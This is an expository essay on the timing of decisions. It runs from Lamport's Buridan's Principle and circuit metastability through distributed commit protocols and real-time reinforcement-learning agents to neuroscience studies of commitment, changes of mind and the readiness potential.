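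An agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true universe is among its hypotheses, even when other agents are learning at the same time. The paper also proves that a prior favouring simple universes always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, since a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, so it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy.

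Levi called act credences useless, but these agents seem to need them. He could reply that an agent in this dilemma needs only the probability that its copy cooperates *given* that it cooperates itself. But in this framework that conditional probability is a ratio, which is undefined if the agent gives its own cooperation a probability of 0. So the agent needs a positive act credence for every option it wants to score.

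An agent that predicts itself well may still score its options incorrectly. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including those about itself and about how its acts correlate with those of others. But the convergence theorem behind this result concerns the history that actually unfolds. Given a choice between $5 and $10, an agent that always takes the $5 and believes that the $10 would bring it nothing can predict everything it sees and still satisfy the definition. The agents approach a stronger equilibrium, based on the true similarities between them, only under additional conditions.

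## Whether a physical device can decide by a deadline

The agent in the five-and-ten problem searches for a proof for a limited time and takes the $10 if it finds none. In theory, it always answers by its deadline. But in *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (2012) argues that no physical device, even one with a clock and a default option, can guarantee an answer by a fixed time if it has to turn a continuously varying input into a discrete choice. Lamport, a computer scientist, wrote the paper in 1984 about a fault that circuit designers already knew about and that he thought affected drivers too.

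### The donkey and the railway crossing

The principle is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. In the traditional story, a donkey stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 and starts the donkey at some point x between them. Let Aₜ(x) be the donkey's position at time t.

1. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1 for every t.
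2. The donkey is a physical mechanism, and where such a mechanism has got to by time t depends continuously on where it started. A small enough change in x makes only a small change in Aₜ(x).
3. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So there are starting points from which the donkey is still between the bales at time t.
4. By continuity again, these starting points fill a range with some width.
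5. This holds for any t, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

The proof assumes nothing about how the donkey chooses, so a cleverer donkey would have the same problem. The range of starting positions that cause it can be extremely narrow, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bale is 10 metres from the midpoint and that the donkey's distance from the midpoint doubles every minute. If it starts 1 centimetre off centre, it reaches a bale in about ten minutes. To be still on its way after a week, it would have to start within about 10^(−3033) metres of the midpoint, a distance far smaller than an atom. Donkeys aren't found starved between bales because nobody could place one that precisely, even on purpose.

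A few seconds of indecision at a railroad crossing can kill a driver. Suppose a train reaches an unguarded crossing at time 0 and a car reaches the stop sign at time x. If the car arrives long before the train, it has crossed to the far side by time 0. If it arrives after the train, it is still on the near side at time 0. The car's position at time 0 depends continuously on x, so for some arrival times the car is on the track. Lamport imagines a driver who starts to cross, hesitates, and switches between the accelerator and the brake. A gate would make this less likely, but it could also come down on the roof of a hesitating car and slow it on the rails.

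The driver is safer if he can wait. In another of Lamport's examples, a driver approaches a tree in the middle of the road and has to pass it on the left or the right. If he slows down more the closer he gets to hitting it, he always stops in time, though he might then sit there for a very long time. A plane can't stop. A pilot who has to pass a balloon can also climb or dive, so his choice isn't discrete, but Lamport shows that he can still hit it. If a plane that starts far enough to the east passes east of the balloon, one that starts far enough above it passes above, and so on, then by continuity some starting position leads straight into the balloon.

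### Ways out

Lamport argues that adding a default, the escape from the principle that people most often suggest, only pushes the decision back one level. A driver who stops whenever he can't tell if it is safe to cross still has to decide whether he can tell, and an arrival time on the border between "clearly safe" and "doubtful" will leave him hesitating about that. In his notes on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport mentions a 2008 newspaper article that proposed settling very close elections by coin toss, to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. Under that rule, there would presumably be lawsuits over whether the count was close enough for a toss.

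The sorting robot's program could limit its number of steps by counting camera frames and returning "left" if neither bin had won by the hundredth. This works every time if the program receives clean 0s and 1s. But the camera has to turn smoothly varying brightness into those 0s and 1s, and a brightness on the border between two numbers can leave the converter undecided. Lamport lists this kind of conversion among the places where the problem arises in computers. The donkey's difficulty therefore remains in the hardware that feeds the program, even when the program has a default.

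Noise can't guarantee a decision by the deadline either, though it seems more promising. The argument for it is that tiny vibrations knock a ball off a knife edge, and brains and circuits are noisy too. Lamport agrees that noise makes it impossible to starve a donkey deliberately, but the donkey can still starve by accident. If the ball's starting position is random, vibrations are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. Noise changes which starting positions prevent a decision in time and makes them unpredictable.

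Lamport is less certain about quantum physics, in which some measurements have only a few possible results. An electron's spin, for instance, is measured as either up or down. He describes a device in which the input sets an electron's spin and a magnet then deflects the electron into an upper or a lower detector. The device has a small chance of giving no answer, although it seems to produce a discrete one in a fixed time. To get the answer by a fixed time, the experimenter has to release the electron from a limited region. By the uncertainty principle, the electron's speed then has no upper limit, so it might pass the magnet too quickly to reach either detector. This argument covers only one device, and Lamport admits that he has no general one. He added in 2012 that a later analysis of such an apparatus had confirmed his conclusion about it.

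In *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017, first written in 1976), Lamport and Palais answer the more technical objection that a circuit that always ends up in one of two stable states seems to be discontinuous, since two almost identical inputs can lead to opposite results. They accept that the final state is a discontinuous function of the input, but their proof requires only that the output over each finite stretch of time depend continuously on the input.

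Their example is a device that produces a positive pulse if one signal arrives first and a negative pulse if another does. Its output can change gradually from the positive pulse to the negative one. The positive pulse comes later and later until, over any fixed stretch of time, there is no pulse, and then the negative pulse moves in from the distant future. If every output must have a pulse that starts before some time r, no gradual change from one pulse to the other is possible. But the inputs can change gradually from "first signal earlier" to "second signal earlier", and the output of a continuous device must then change gradually too. Some of those inputs must therefore leave the device undecided at time r.

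Two ways of avoiding the problem work, but neither is much use at a level crossing. One is to fix the choice in advance, like a driver who always waits for the train even if it is due in an hour. The other is to allow outcomes between the options, like someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and has half of each.

### What the principle leaves open

According to the principle, there is no upper limit on how long a decision can take. Each decision can still happen at a definite time, and the donkey does reach a bale from almost every starting point. The principle doesn't specify how often a device will be slow.

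No observation can show that a device's decision time has no upper limit. As Lamport notes, an arbiter (a device that makes a discrete decision from a continuous input) that has failed to decide for a week might still always decide within a year. He compares the principle to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, which no measurement of finite precision can confirm exactly. In practice, a decision may occasionally take far longer than expected. A well-designed test circuit can make an arbiter that normally decides in a microsecond take milliseconds. Lamport and Palais say that an approximate theory of a device can't establish whether the time is "really" unbounded. The donkey that has to stand within 10^(−3033) metres of the midpoint illustrates this, since no physical theory is reliable at that scale.

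The argument seems to extend to people. It applies when a continuous mechanism has to make a discrete choice from a continuous range of inputs, and people who drive, walk or listen to speech appear to meet these conditions. If so, nobody can be certain of deciding in time. This is a problem for Shepherd's suggestion that people can form an intention at will when they run out of time to deliberate, because although they may be able to do so very reliably, success is not guaranteed.

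It may also affect whom we blame. Suppose a woman sees a child near a pond and hesitates between running over and shouting until it is too late. If she was stuck like the donkey, she may have an excuse for failing to act that someone who pushed the child in could not have. One could reply that her failure was still wrong, even if she isn't to blame for it. Similarly, a person who doesn't do what she thinks best may be undecided about whether to start rather than weak-willed.

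These conclusions depend on how often people get stuck for this reason, and nobody seems to know. Someone who dithers for ten seconds at a crossing may just be frightened. Lamport calls it an open question whether the principle has caused any real accidents, and complains that psychologists have overlooked it. He cites two models of reaction time that predict ever longer delays as the evidence approaches the point where the correct answer changes, and says that researchers nevertheless drew curves with a maximum through their data. (Threshold models of choice in the brain, in which evidence builds up to a fixed level, also produce slow decisions when the evidence is balanced.)

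### Undecided circuits

Engineers have measured in circuits the failure to decide in time that Lamport could only suspect in drivers. When a keyboard or a disk needs attention, it sets a flag, which the computer checks before each instruction. Suppose 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes". If the flag is changing during the check, the computer may read 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits will treat as "yes" and others as "no". The computer can respond now or one instruction later with little difference, but all its circuits need to act on the same answer.

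Engineers call the undecided state metastability. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, models a storage element as two amplifiers that drive each other away from the middle voltage. If V is the difference between their voltages, then

dV/dt = V/τ, so V(t) = V₀ · exp(t/τ),

where V₀ is the difference at the start and τ is a time that depends on the circuit. The sign of V₀ determines whether the result is 0 or 1. The element has decided once the size of V reaches a fixed level V₁, which takes

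t = τ · ln(V₁/|V₀|).

Suppose τ is 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and V₁ is a tenth of a volt. If the element starts a millionth of a volt off balance, it takes about 0.58 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to decide. Starting 100,000 times closer to balance only doubles that time, but an element that started exactly in balance would never decide.

In practice nobody knows V₀. The element is still undecided at time t only if it started within V₁ · exp(−t/τ) of balance. If all small values of V₀ are equally likely, the probability that it is still undecided is exp(−t/τ).

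Engineers use this to calculate how often a circuit will fail because it is still undecided when something reads it. The mean time between failures is

MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T₀ × clock rate × event rate),

where t is the time the circuit has to decide and T₀ is a short window around each clock tick in which a changing input can cause metastability. Take τ = 50 picoseconds, T₀ = 50 picoseconds, a clock that ticks a billion times a second (1 GHz), and an input that changes 100 million times a second (100 MHz). Multiplying the last three numbers gives 5 million, so the circuit becomes metastable five million times a second.

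| Time allowed for deciding | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 1 ns | 97 seconds |
| 1.5 ns | 25 days |
| 2 ns | 1,500 years |
| 3 ns | 720 billion years |

The second nanosecond makes failures about 485 million times rarer. By Kinniment's (2009) rule of thumb, one such circuit needs about 35τ to go a century between failures, and the figures above would require 37τ. The failure rate depends heavily on conditions. In one of Ginosar's examples, low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds, and a circuit with a nanosecond to decide then fails about every two minutes, even though its input changes only a thousand times a second. Failures also become more frequent as circuits are added. Among a thousand of the circuits in the table, each with 2 nanoseconds to decide, one would fail about every 18 months.

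The usual remedy is a synchronizer, in which a second storage element reads the first after a full clock tick. By then, the first has almost certainly settled on 0 or 1, although not always on the new value. The output therefore changes either one or two ticks after the input, and nobody can predict which. The rest of the computer can tolerate this uncertain delay because it almost always receives a proper 0 or 1.

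Ginosar tells a story about a spacecraft whose power supply burned out in tests before launch. Two synchronizers had read the same signal in parallel, and one had settled on 1 and the other on 0. As a result, too many units switched on at once. The spacecraft as a whole had not made a decision, even though each synchronizer had made a valid one. The version of the sorting robot with no output register could fail in the same way if its arm prepared for the left bin while its scheduler prepared for the right.

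Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen (2016), in *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, cite a 1981 result by Marino that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or even detect metastability, and they propose to contain it instead. Suppose a circuit measures how far its clock differs from another, and the answer is on the border between x and x + 1 ticks. In a Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which neighbours differ by a single bit, only that bit needs to be undecided. The circuit calculates with the undecided bit as it is, then converts the result into a slight adjustment of the clock's speed, where a value between two adjustments does no harm. The circuit thus corrects its clock without deciding between x and x + 1, which saves the time a synchronizer would spend waiting.

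A circuit can also produce a definite result if every way of resolving the undecided bits leads to the same one. Checking for this first would make it possible to skip any decision that makes no difference. But Bund, Leshem and Medina (2026) prove in *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* that no program can determine, for every program and input, how many different results remain possible. Even for a single undecided bit and a limited number of steps, the corresponding problem is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It becomes easy if the program is fast and only a few bits are undecided.

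### A decision point made on purpose

Sometimes several computers have to act as one. When a customer pays for a delivery, for example, one machine has to take the money and another has to reserve a place in the van. If only one does its part, somebody loses out. Databases solve this problem with two-phase commit. Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck described it in 1986 in *Transaction Management in the R∗ Distributed Database Management System*. One process, the coordinator, runs the procedure, and the others are its subordinates.

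1. The coordinator asks every subordinate to prepare.
2. A subordinate that is willing to go ahead writes this in its log, in storage that survives a crash, and then votes yes. A subordinate that isn't willing votes no, which is a veto.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes a commit record in its own log and waits until the record is in permanent storage.
4. It then tells the subordinates to commit. Each one records this, acknowledges it, and makes its changes final.

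Mohan and colleagues call the completion of the coordinator's write the commit point. If the coordinator crashes before then, it finds no commit record when it restarts, so it cancels the transaction. If it crashes just afterwards, it finds the record and keeps sending the instruction until every subordinate has acknowledged it. Step 3 must come before step 4. If the coordinator sent the instruction first and crashed before writing the record, one machine might take the money while another cancelled the van.

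After the commit point, the transaction has been decided, but the subordinates don't know it yet and may not find out for a long time. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, point out that if the coordinator fails after every subordinate has voted yes, the subordinates can't tell whether it committed or cancelled, and have to wait until someone repairs it. A subordinate that votes yes also gives up the option of cancelling by itself, so it is committed, in the sense of having lost options, before anyone has decided the outcome.

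Dennett's British Empire had no single day on which it learned of the peace. The databases are just as spread out, but their designers made writing the commit record the moment of decision by having every machine follow rules that make its later behaviour depend on that record. Calling the record "the decision" would not have been enough without those rules.

The event can be spread across several machines. Gray and Lamport avoid waiting for a broken coordinator by using Paxos, an algorithm in which a group of machines called acceptors choose a value. The value is chosen once a majority has accepted it in the same numbered round. With three acceptors, this happens when the second one accepts, even if neither has received any word of the other's acceptance. The leader, which proposes values, can detect the choice only when their messages arrive. If the leader fails before then, a new one requests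 the acceptance records of a majority of the acceptors. These may show only that a value might already have been chosen, in which case the new leader has to propose the same value. This preserves any choice already made, even if no machine has detected it yet.

None of this guarantees an answer by a deadline. Gray and Lamport cite a theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which implies that if messages can take any length of time and even one machine may fail, no deterministic procedure can both keep the machines consistent and guarantee progress. Real systems use time limits, and a coordinator that hasn't received all the votes in time sensibly cancels the transaction. But a vote can arrive almost exactly when the time runs out, and some circuit in the coordinator then has to settle which came first. Like the donkey, that circuit can get stuck, though the chance is extremely small.

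### A world that keeps moving

The machines in two-phase commit can hold a payment while they wait, but a train keeps moving while its driver thinks. Ramstedt and Pal's 2019 framework drops the assumption that the environment waits for the agent. They also built a learning algorithm for that setting, and it did better than Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading method, both in real time and in the ordinary setting where the environment waits.

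Muppidi and colleagues treat that framework, with its fixed delay of one step, as a special case of their own framework, in which the agent picks the delay. If the agent has not submitted an action when the next frame is due, the environment applies a fallback action, which is usually to do nothing. In Lamport's terms, this is a default, and it is only as reliable as the hardware's detection of whether an action arrived before the frame.

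Being slow harms an agent in two ways. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) compares it with an ideal agent and divides its total loss, or regret, into three parts:

Δ(real time) = Δ(learning) + Δ(inaction) + Δ(delay).

An agent would lose some performance while learning even if the environment paused for each decision, because it has to explore. It also loses performance to inaction when it acts too seldom, and to delay because each action responds to an outdated observation.

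More hardware can remove the loss from inaction. Suppose an agent's neural network has ten layers and each takes half a time step, so a full pass takes five steps. If the agent finishes one pass before it starts the next, it acts on only one step in five. With parallel hardware, each layer can start on a new observation as soon as it finishes the previous one. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the loss from inaction is then zero, however many layers there are, as long as no layer needs more than one time step. The delay remains, because every action is still based on an observation from several steps earlier. Such an agent also works on several decisions at once, so one can't divide its time into a period of deliberation followed by a moment of choice.

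Language models are much slower than these networks, and a common solution is to give an agent both a quick process and a slow one. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compares "reactive" agents, which limit their reasoning to respond quickly, with "planning" agents, which reason at length. The paper's own agent, AgileThinker, does both, and its advantage over either kind alone appears as tasks get harder and time gets shorter. Schneider and colleagues describe another method, in which a faster language model reads the slower one's unfinished reasoning and infers an action from it. The slower model then has a provisional answer at every moment, much like the default act of Skyrms's deliberators, but a second model has to infer it. In their own work, Schneider and colleagues train a single model under time pressure, starting with slow environments and gradually speeding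 them up.

### When to stop thinking

An agent that can choose how long to think needs a way to tell whether more thought is worthwhile. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed measuring the value of a computation as the expected utility of carrying it out and then doing whatever looks best, minus the expected utility of acting at once on what looks best now. The first term includes any utility lost because of the time the computation takes.

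*Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in real-time games, gives the example of Tetris, in which a player has to place falling pieces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best placement a player has found is worth 6. Another has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and a 70% chance of being worth 3, and a short search would reveal which. If the piece is still high above the stack, the search costs nothing, and it leaves the player with an expected

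0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2,

so its value is 1.2. When the piece is lower, there might be a 25% chance that it lands badly, for a score of 0, before the search is over. The player can then expect only 0.75 × 7.2 = 5.4, so the value of the search is −0.6 and she should place the piece at once. The options are the same in both cases, but whether she should already have decided depends on how far the piece has fallen.

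On this measure, a computation that can't change what the agent does has no value, or negative value if the delay does any harm. Thinking about two options that are known to be almost equally good is also worth very little, because choosing the worse one would do little harm. Yet a donkey or a circuit takes longest to decide when its options are almost equal. An agent that stopped thinking when it was no longer worth the time would avoid many of the long delays faced by an agent that waits for a clear winner. At the railway crossing, for example, stopping promptly and crossing promptly may be about equally good for the driver, and both are far better than continuing to compare them.

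However, calculating the value of a search also takes time. The player could ask whether that calculation is worth doing, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. If she had to answer each new question before the previous one, she would never start.

In practice the regress ends in a rule that the agent follows without assessing it. Russell and Wefald simplified the calculation by assuming that the agent would act immediately after one more computation. This keeps the estimate quick, but it undervalues searches that are useful only in combination. The small network that chooses the thinking time for Muppidi and colleagues' agent learned to do so during training, and the agent doesn't compute whether to consult it during play. If a rule gives good results across the situations an agent meets, the agent seems to gain nothing by stopping to justify it each time, although this will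 not satisfy someone who believes that a rational agent must deliberate about every step. In Tetris, stopping to justify the rule would often lose the agent the game.

Such a rule doesn't remove Lamport's problem, because a physical device still has to follow it. If the rule is to stop when the gain from searching falls below the loss it causes, the device may have to compare two nearly equal quantities. A digital computer can compare them as numbers in a fixed number of ticks and break a tie in favour of acting. The remaining risk is in the converters and synchronizers that supply the numbers, and engineers can reduce it as far as they like by giving these components a few more nanoseconds.

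## When brains commit to a choice

The sorting robot settles on a bin because its program stops reading frames once the score for that bin crosses a threshold. Many neuroscientists describe animals as deciding in much the same way when judging which way a cloud of dots is moving or which side more clicks are coming from. If they are right, a brain ignores further evidence after reaching the threshold, even if the dots and clicks continue. Researchers can now look for such a moment in single decisions by recording from hundreds of neurons at once.

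### Evidence up to a threshold

In the standard model, bounded drift-diffusion, the animal keeps a running total V of noisy evidence. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence*, a study of monkeys judging moving dots, gives the equation

dV = κ(C + C₀)dt + dW.

C is the strength of the motion, positive for rightward and negative for leftward. κ is the animal's sensitivity to it, C₀ is a constant bias, and dW is random noise with variance dt. V starts at 0. The animal chooses right if V reaches a bound at +B, and left if it reaches −B.

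Let μ = κ(C + C₀) be the average speed at which V moves. The probability of reaching the right-hand bound first is 1/(1 + exp(−2μB)), and the average time to reach either bound is (B/μ) · tanh(μB), or B² if μ is 0.

| Evidence for "right" (μ) | Bound (B) | Chance of choosing right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.33 s |
| 1 | 1.3 | 93% | 1.12 s |

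Stronger evidence makes choices faster and more accurate. A higher bound also makes them more accurate, but slower. When the evidence is balanced, noise still moves the total to one of the bounds, although there is no upper limit on how long this can take.

If the animal may answer whenever it likes, it answers when the total reaches a bound. If the experimenter decides how long the evidence lasts, a total that reaches a bound stays there, and later evidence makes no difference. If the total is still between the bounds when the evidence ends, its sign determines the answer, so the animal can choose without the total reaching a bound. Late evidence should therefore matter only in trials where the total has not yet reached a bound. An average over all trials would hide this, because the influence of the evidence would seem to fade gradually.

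### A commitment time in rats

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, trained rats to keep their noses in a central port for 1.5 seconds while loudspeakers on the left and right played random clicks. The clicking lasted between 0.2 and 1 second and averaged 40 clicks a second. The ratio between the two sides ranged from 39:1 in the easiest trials to 26:14 in the hardest. A rat got water if it then turned to the side with more clicks. Because it had to wait before turning, it could decide well before it moved. Probes in 12 rats recorded about 318 neurons each per session, in six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum.

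The researchers first used a neural network to find a few variables that could account for the firing of all these neurons, and to work out how those variables changed with and without clicks. The network had no built-in threshold and no information about which way the rat turned. Two variables were enough. Early in a trial, the clicks pushed the brain's state in one direction. Later, the clicks had little effect, and the state moved mostly by itself in a largely perpendicular direction. Luo and colleagues proposed that the rat commits to a choice at the transition between these two phases.

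To find when this change happened in single trials, the researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model in which each neuron responds to the running total one way before the total reaches a bound and another way afterwards. They defined the commitment time as the point when the model's probability that the total had reached a bound rose above 80%. They could identify this time in about 35% of trials. It varied widely relative to both the clicks and the movement, and sometimes came a second or more before the rat moved.

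If the rat had settled on a choice by the commitment time, later clicks should not have affected which way it turned. The researchers tested this in 9,397 trials in which the clicks played for at least 0.2 seconds both before and after the commitment time. Clicks influenced the choice before that time, but their influence dropped abruptly to zero after it. When the researchers lined the trials up by the first click instead, the abrupt drop disappeared and the influence changed smoothly. Rats were also less accurate in trials without a commitment time, and commitment times were more common when the evidence was strong, as the model predicts.

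This resembles the robot's crossing at 3.1 seconds more closely than anything a person could report about a decision. But the commitment time depends partly on the model. In the model, a total that reaches a bound can never leave it, so a rat cannot commit to the left and then change its mind. The calculation also uses data from the whole trial, including the rat's final choice. Suppose a rat's neurons indicated "left" at 0.4 seconds, but later clicks favoured the right and the rat turned right. Its final choice would count against an early commitment to the left, so the trial might get a later commitment time or none. The analysis could therefore miss some trials in which late clicks changed the choice.

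The two-phase finding is more reliable because it came from a network that used neither a bound nor the rats' choices. To test the commitment time more strictly, researchers could estimate it using only neural activity up to that moment, then play extra clicks on the other side and see whether the rat still turned as expected.

About 65% of trials had no detected commitment time. In some of them the total may never have reached a bound, and in others the recordings may have been too unclear to show it. The rats still turned one way or the other in these trials, so many of their choices may not have been settled before the clicks ended.

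### A burst that ends the decision

The rat experiment shows when later evidence stops mattering, but not which part of the brain stops the accumulation. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, looked for the stopping mechanism in two monkeys. The monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and answered when they were ready by looking at a target on the left or right. The researchers recorded simultaneously from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity builds up during such decisions, and the superior colliculus, a connected midbrain structure that helps produce eye movements.

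Activity in LIP and the colliculus looked similar when averaged over many trials, but quite different in single trials. LIP activity wandered up and down while drifting towards an answer, like V in the equation, whereas the colliculus fired in bursts. A large burst began about 150 milliseconds before the eyes moved. A brief pulse of extra motion in the dots affected LIP for several hundred milliseconds but the colliculus for much less time. This suggests that LIP holds the running total and the colliculus responds when the total is high enough.

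To test this, Stine and colleagues injected a neuron-silencing drug into the colliculus on one side of the brain. Each colliculus mainly serves eye movements towards the opposite side. If the colliculus applies the threshold, the drug should make the threshold harder to reach, so the monkeys should choose the target on the side opposite the injection less often, take longer when they do choose it, and make better use of the evidence because they collect more of it. All three happened. In the fitted model, the threshold for that target rose by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after an injection of salt water. Choices of that target took 0.18 seconds longer, while simple eye movements to a target took only 0.05 seconds longer, so the drug did more than slow the eyes. LIP activity also climbed higher before the monkey answered.

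To fit the results, the model needed a shift in how evidence was weighted as well as a higher threshold. Still, this is better evidence of a stopping mechanism than a recording alone, because the researchers interfered with the mechanism and decisions ended later.

But a burst doesn't always end a decision. In 10.4% of trials the colliculus produced smaller bursts without an eye movement, and the monkey went on deliberating. Stine and colleagues found that the best predictor of a decision's end was a sudden rise in LIP activity from an already high level. They suggest that a rise from a lower level can set off a burst that other parts of the brain then suppress. So the start of a burst isn't enough to show that the monkey has decided.

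In this task the monkey answers as soon as it has decided, which makes it hard to separate the end of deliberation from the start of the eye movement. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* describes a way to separate them. When two monkeys had finished deciding, they looked at a neutral target, which turned off the dots. They later looked at a second target to report the direction they had chosen. The first eye movement therefore shows when they decided, but not which direction they had chosen.

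### Changing course

*Changing your mind* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) defines a decision as a commitment to a proposition or plan of action. Yet in its experiment, people sometimes abandoned such commitments within moments. Participants judged the direction of moving dots and answered by moving a handle to a target on the left or right, about 20 centimetres away. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move. Usually the hand went straight to a target, but sometimes it set off towards one and then swerved to the other.

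The dots had gone by then, so the people who swerved had no new evidence to look at. According to *Metacognition in human decision-making*, they corrected a wrong answer more often than they changed a right answer to a wrong one. On trials where they swerved, the dots had tended to favour the first target and then, just before the movement began, the second. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, attribute the swerves to delays in the nervous system. The eyes take in the last of the evidence before the hand starts to move, but the brain can only process it afterwards. If this late evidence pushes the accumulated total past a second threshold, the "change-of-mind bound", the hand changes course.

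On this account, the first threshold starts the movement but doesn't settle the choice. Defenders of the event view can reply that the person made two decisions in quick succession, which Mele's definition allows. But if deciding means settling, the person had not decided when the hand started moving.

Delayed evidence cannot explain every change of mind. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients answered with a computer mouse while the evidence stayed on the screen. With no time pressure, they had little reason to start moving before they had chosen, yet they switched targets in about 10% of trials. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found that people also switched when no new evidence arrived after their first response. Most of these switches followed slow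 responses, which suggests that a different mechanism caused them.

People also seem to hold to a choice more firmly when switching takes more effort. *Embodied decisions as active inference* notes that people change their minds less often when the targets are farther apart. Its simulated agent behaved similarly, with 29 changes of mind in 100 trials when the targets were close together, 20 at a medium distance and 8 when they were far apart. In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset Depend on the State of the Motor System*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) pushed people's arms during reaches toward a target that gave larger rewards in some places than in others. A push could make a person switch to a path they had not chosen at first. A choice may therefore last partly because the arm is already moving, and not only because the brain has stopped weighing the options.

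These results are hard to compare directly with those from the rats. The rats had to keep still while they listened, and the model used to identify when they committed to a choice did not allow for changes of mind.

### Several actions prepared at once

The brain can begin preparing more than one movement before it chooses between them. Paul Cisek and colleagues tested this by showing monkeys two possible targets in opposite directions and revealing only later which was correct. As *Should I stay or should I go?* describes, neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, represented both reaches during the wait. When the monkeys learned which target was correct, activity for that reach grew stronger and activity for the other faded.

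This looks like two plans competing, but *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* notes that Dekleva and others (2018) interpret it differently. An average over trials would also show both reaches if the monkey had planned one of them in half the trials and the other in the rest. The recordings from the colliculus show how misleading such averages can be.

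*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, a later paper from Cisek's group, uses a task in which tokens gradually provide evidence for one target or the other. The group's "urgency-gating" model multiplies the current evidence by a signal that grows with time, and the animal commits when the product reaches a threshold, so weak evidence is enough after a long wait. The group asks whether choosing and moving are two modes of a single system or the work of separate modules that pass on a result.

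*Turning decisions into actions*, a commentary on this work, compares the system to a traveller in a landscape. During deliberation the traveller is on an open plain and can easily change direction. As urgency grows, the competition between actions intensifies, until the traveller enters a valley and can only follow it. The same network of neurons in the premotor and motor cortex supports both deliberation and commitment.

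Such a system has no headquarters, like the British Empire in Dennett's example, but it could still switch from one mode to the other fairly quickly, as the rats' brains seemed to do. The time of the decision would then be reasonably definite.

Decision time depends partly on the brain's state before the evidence arrives. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics* found that activity in monkeys' premotor cortex before the stimulus appeared predicted how fast the monkeys would respond but not which option they would choose.

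### Moving for no particular reason

In Benjamin Libet's experiment, people had no evidence to weigh. They moved a finger whenever they felt like it and used a clock to report when they had become aware of deciding to move. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity that starts about two seconds before such movements. People reported becoming aware of their decision several hundred milliseconds after the build-up began, so many readers concluded that the brain had already decided by then. *The performance of mind* objects that the participants had consciously decided to move when they agreed to take part, before the build-up began, and that only the exact time was still open.

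Aaron Schurger and colleagues questioned in 2012 whether the start of the build-up marks any event in the brain. As *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* explains, they modelled the activity as noise that accumulates but also leaks away, and that triggers a movement when it crosses a threshold. In symbols,

dx = (I − kx)dt + c · dW,

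where I is a weak constant push towards moving, k is the rate of the leak and c is the strength of the noise. The push keeps x a little below the threshold, and a chance fluctuation eventually takes it across.

Researchers obtain the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. In this model, x must have been rising shortly before it crossed the threshold, so the average shows a smooth climb even though nothing special happened when the climb began. Averaging a river's level over the ten days before each flood would also give a rising curve, even if only the last day's rain had made each flood certain. *Probing for intentions: The early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of motor preparation* reports that Schurger's model fits the shape of the readiness potential and how long people wait before moving.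 In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time, and Waiting Time*, Schurger (2018) replaced the model's simple noise with noise that is correlated over time, as it is in real brains.

*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* notes that, on this account, the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of the decision. That would remove the long gap that made Libet's result striking. But a good fit doesn't prove that the build-up is only noise, and researchers still dispute what the readiness potential reflects.

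The experiment also leaves open whether a person can still stop once the build-up has begun. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) had people play a game against a computer. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, players could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked after a green light, and they earned points if they did so before a red light came on. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers then used brain recordings to train the computer to detect a player's readiness potential and turn on the red light in response. Players could still cancel a movement after the build-up had started if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun.

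The start of the readiness potential is therefore not a point of no return. The 200 millisecond figure is the latest time at which a signal is still useful. Players had to see the light and react to it, so the brain's last chance to halt the movement must come somewhat later. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports that muscles sometimes begin to act in trials where people stop successfully. The point of no return also varies from trial to trial, and according to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether it has passed. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* puts the point at about 130 milliseconds before the movement, using another method that asks people to cancel a movement when they hear or see a probe.

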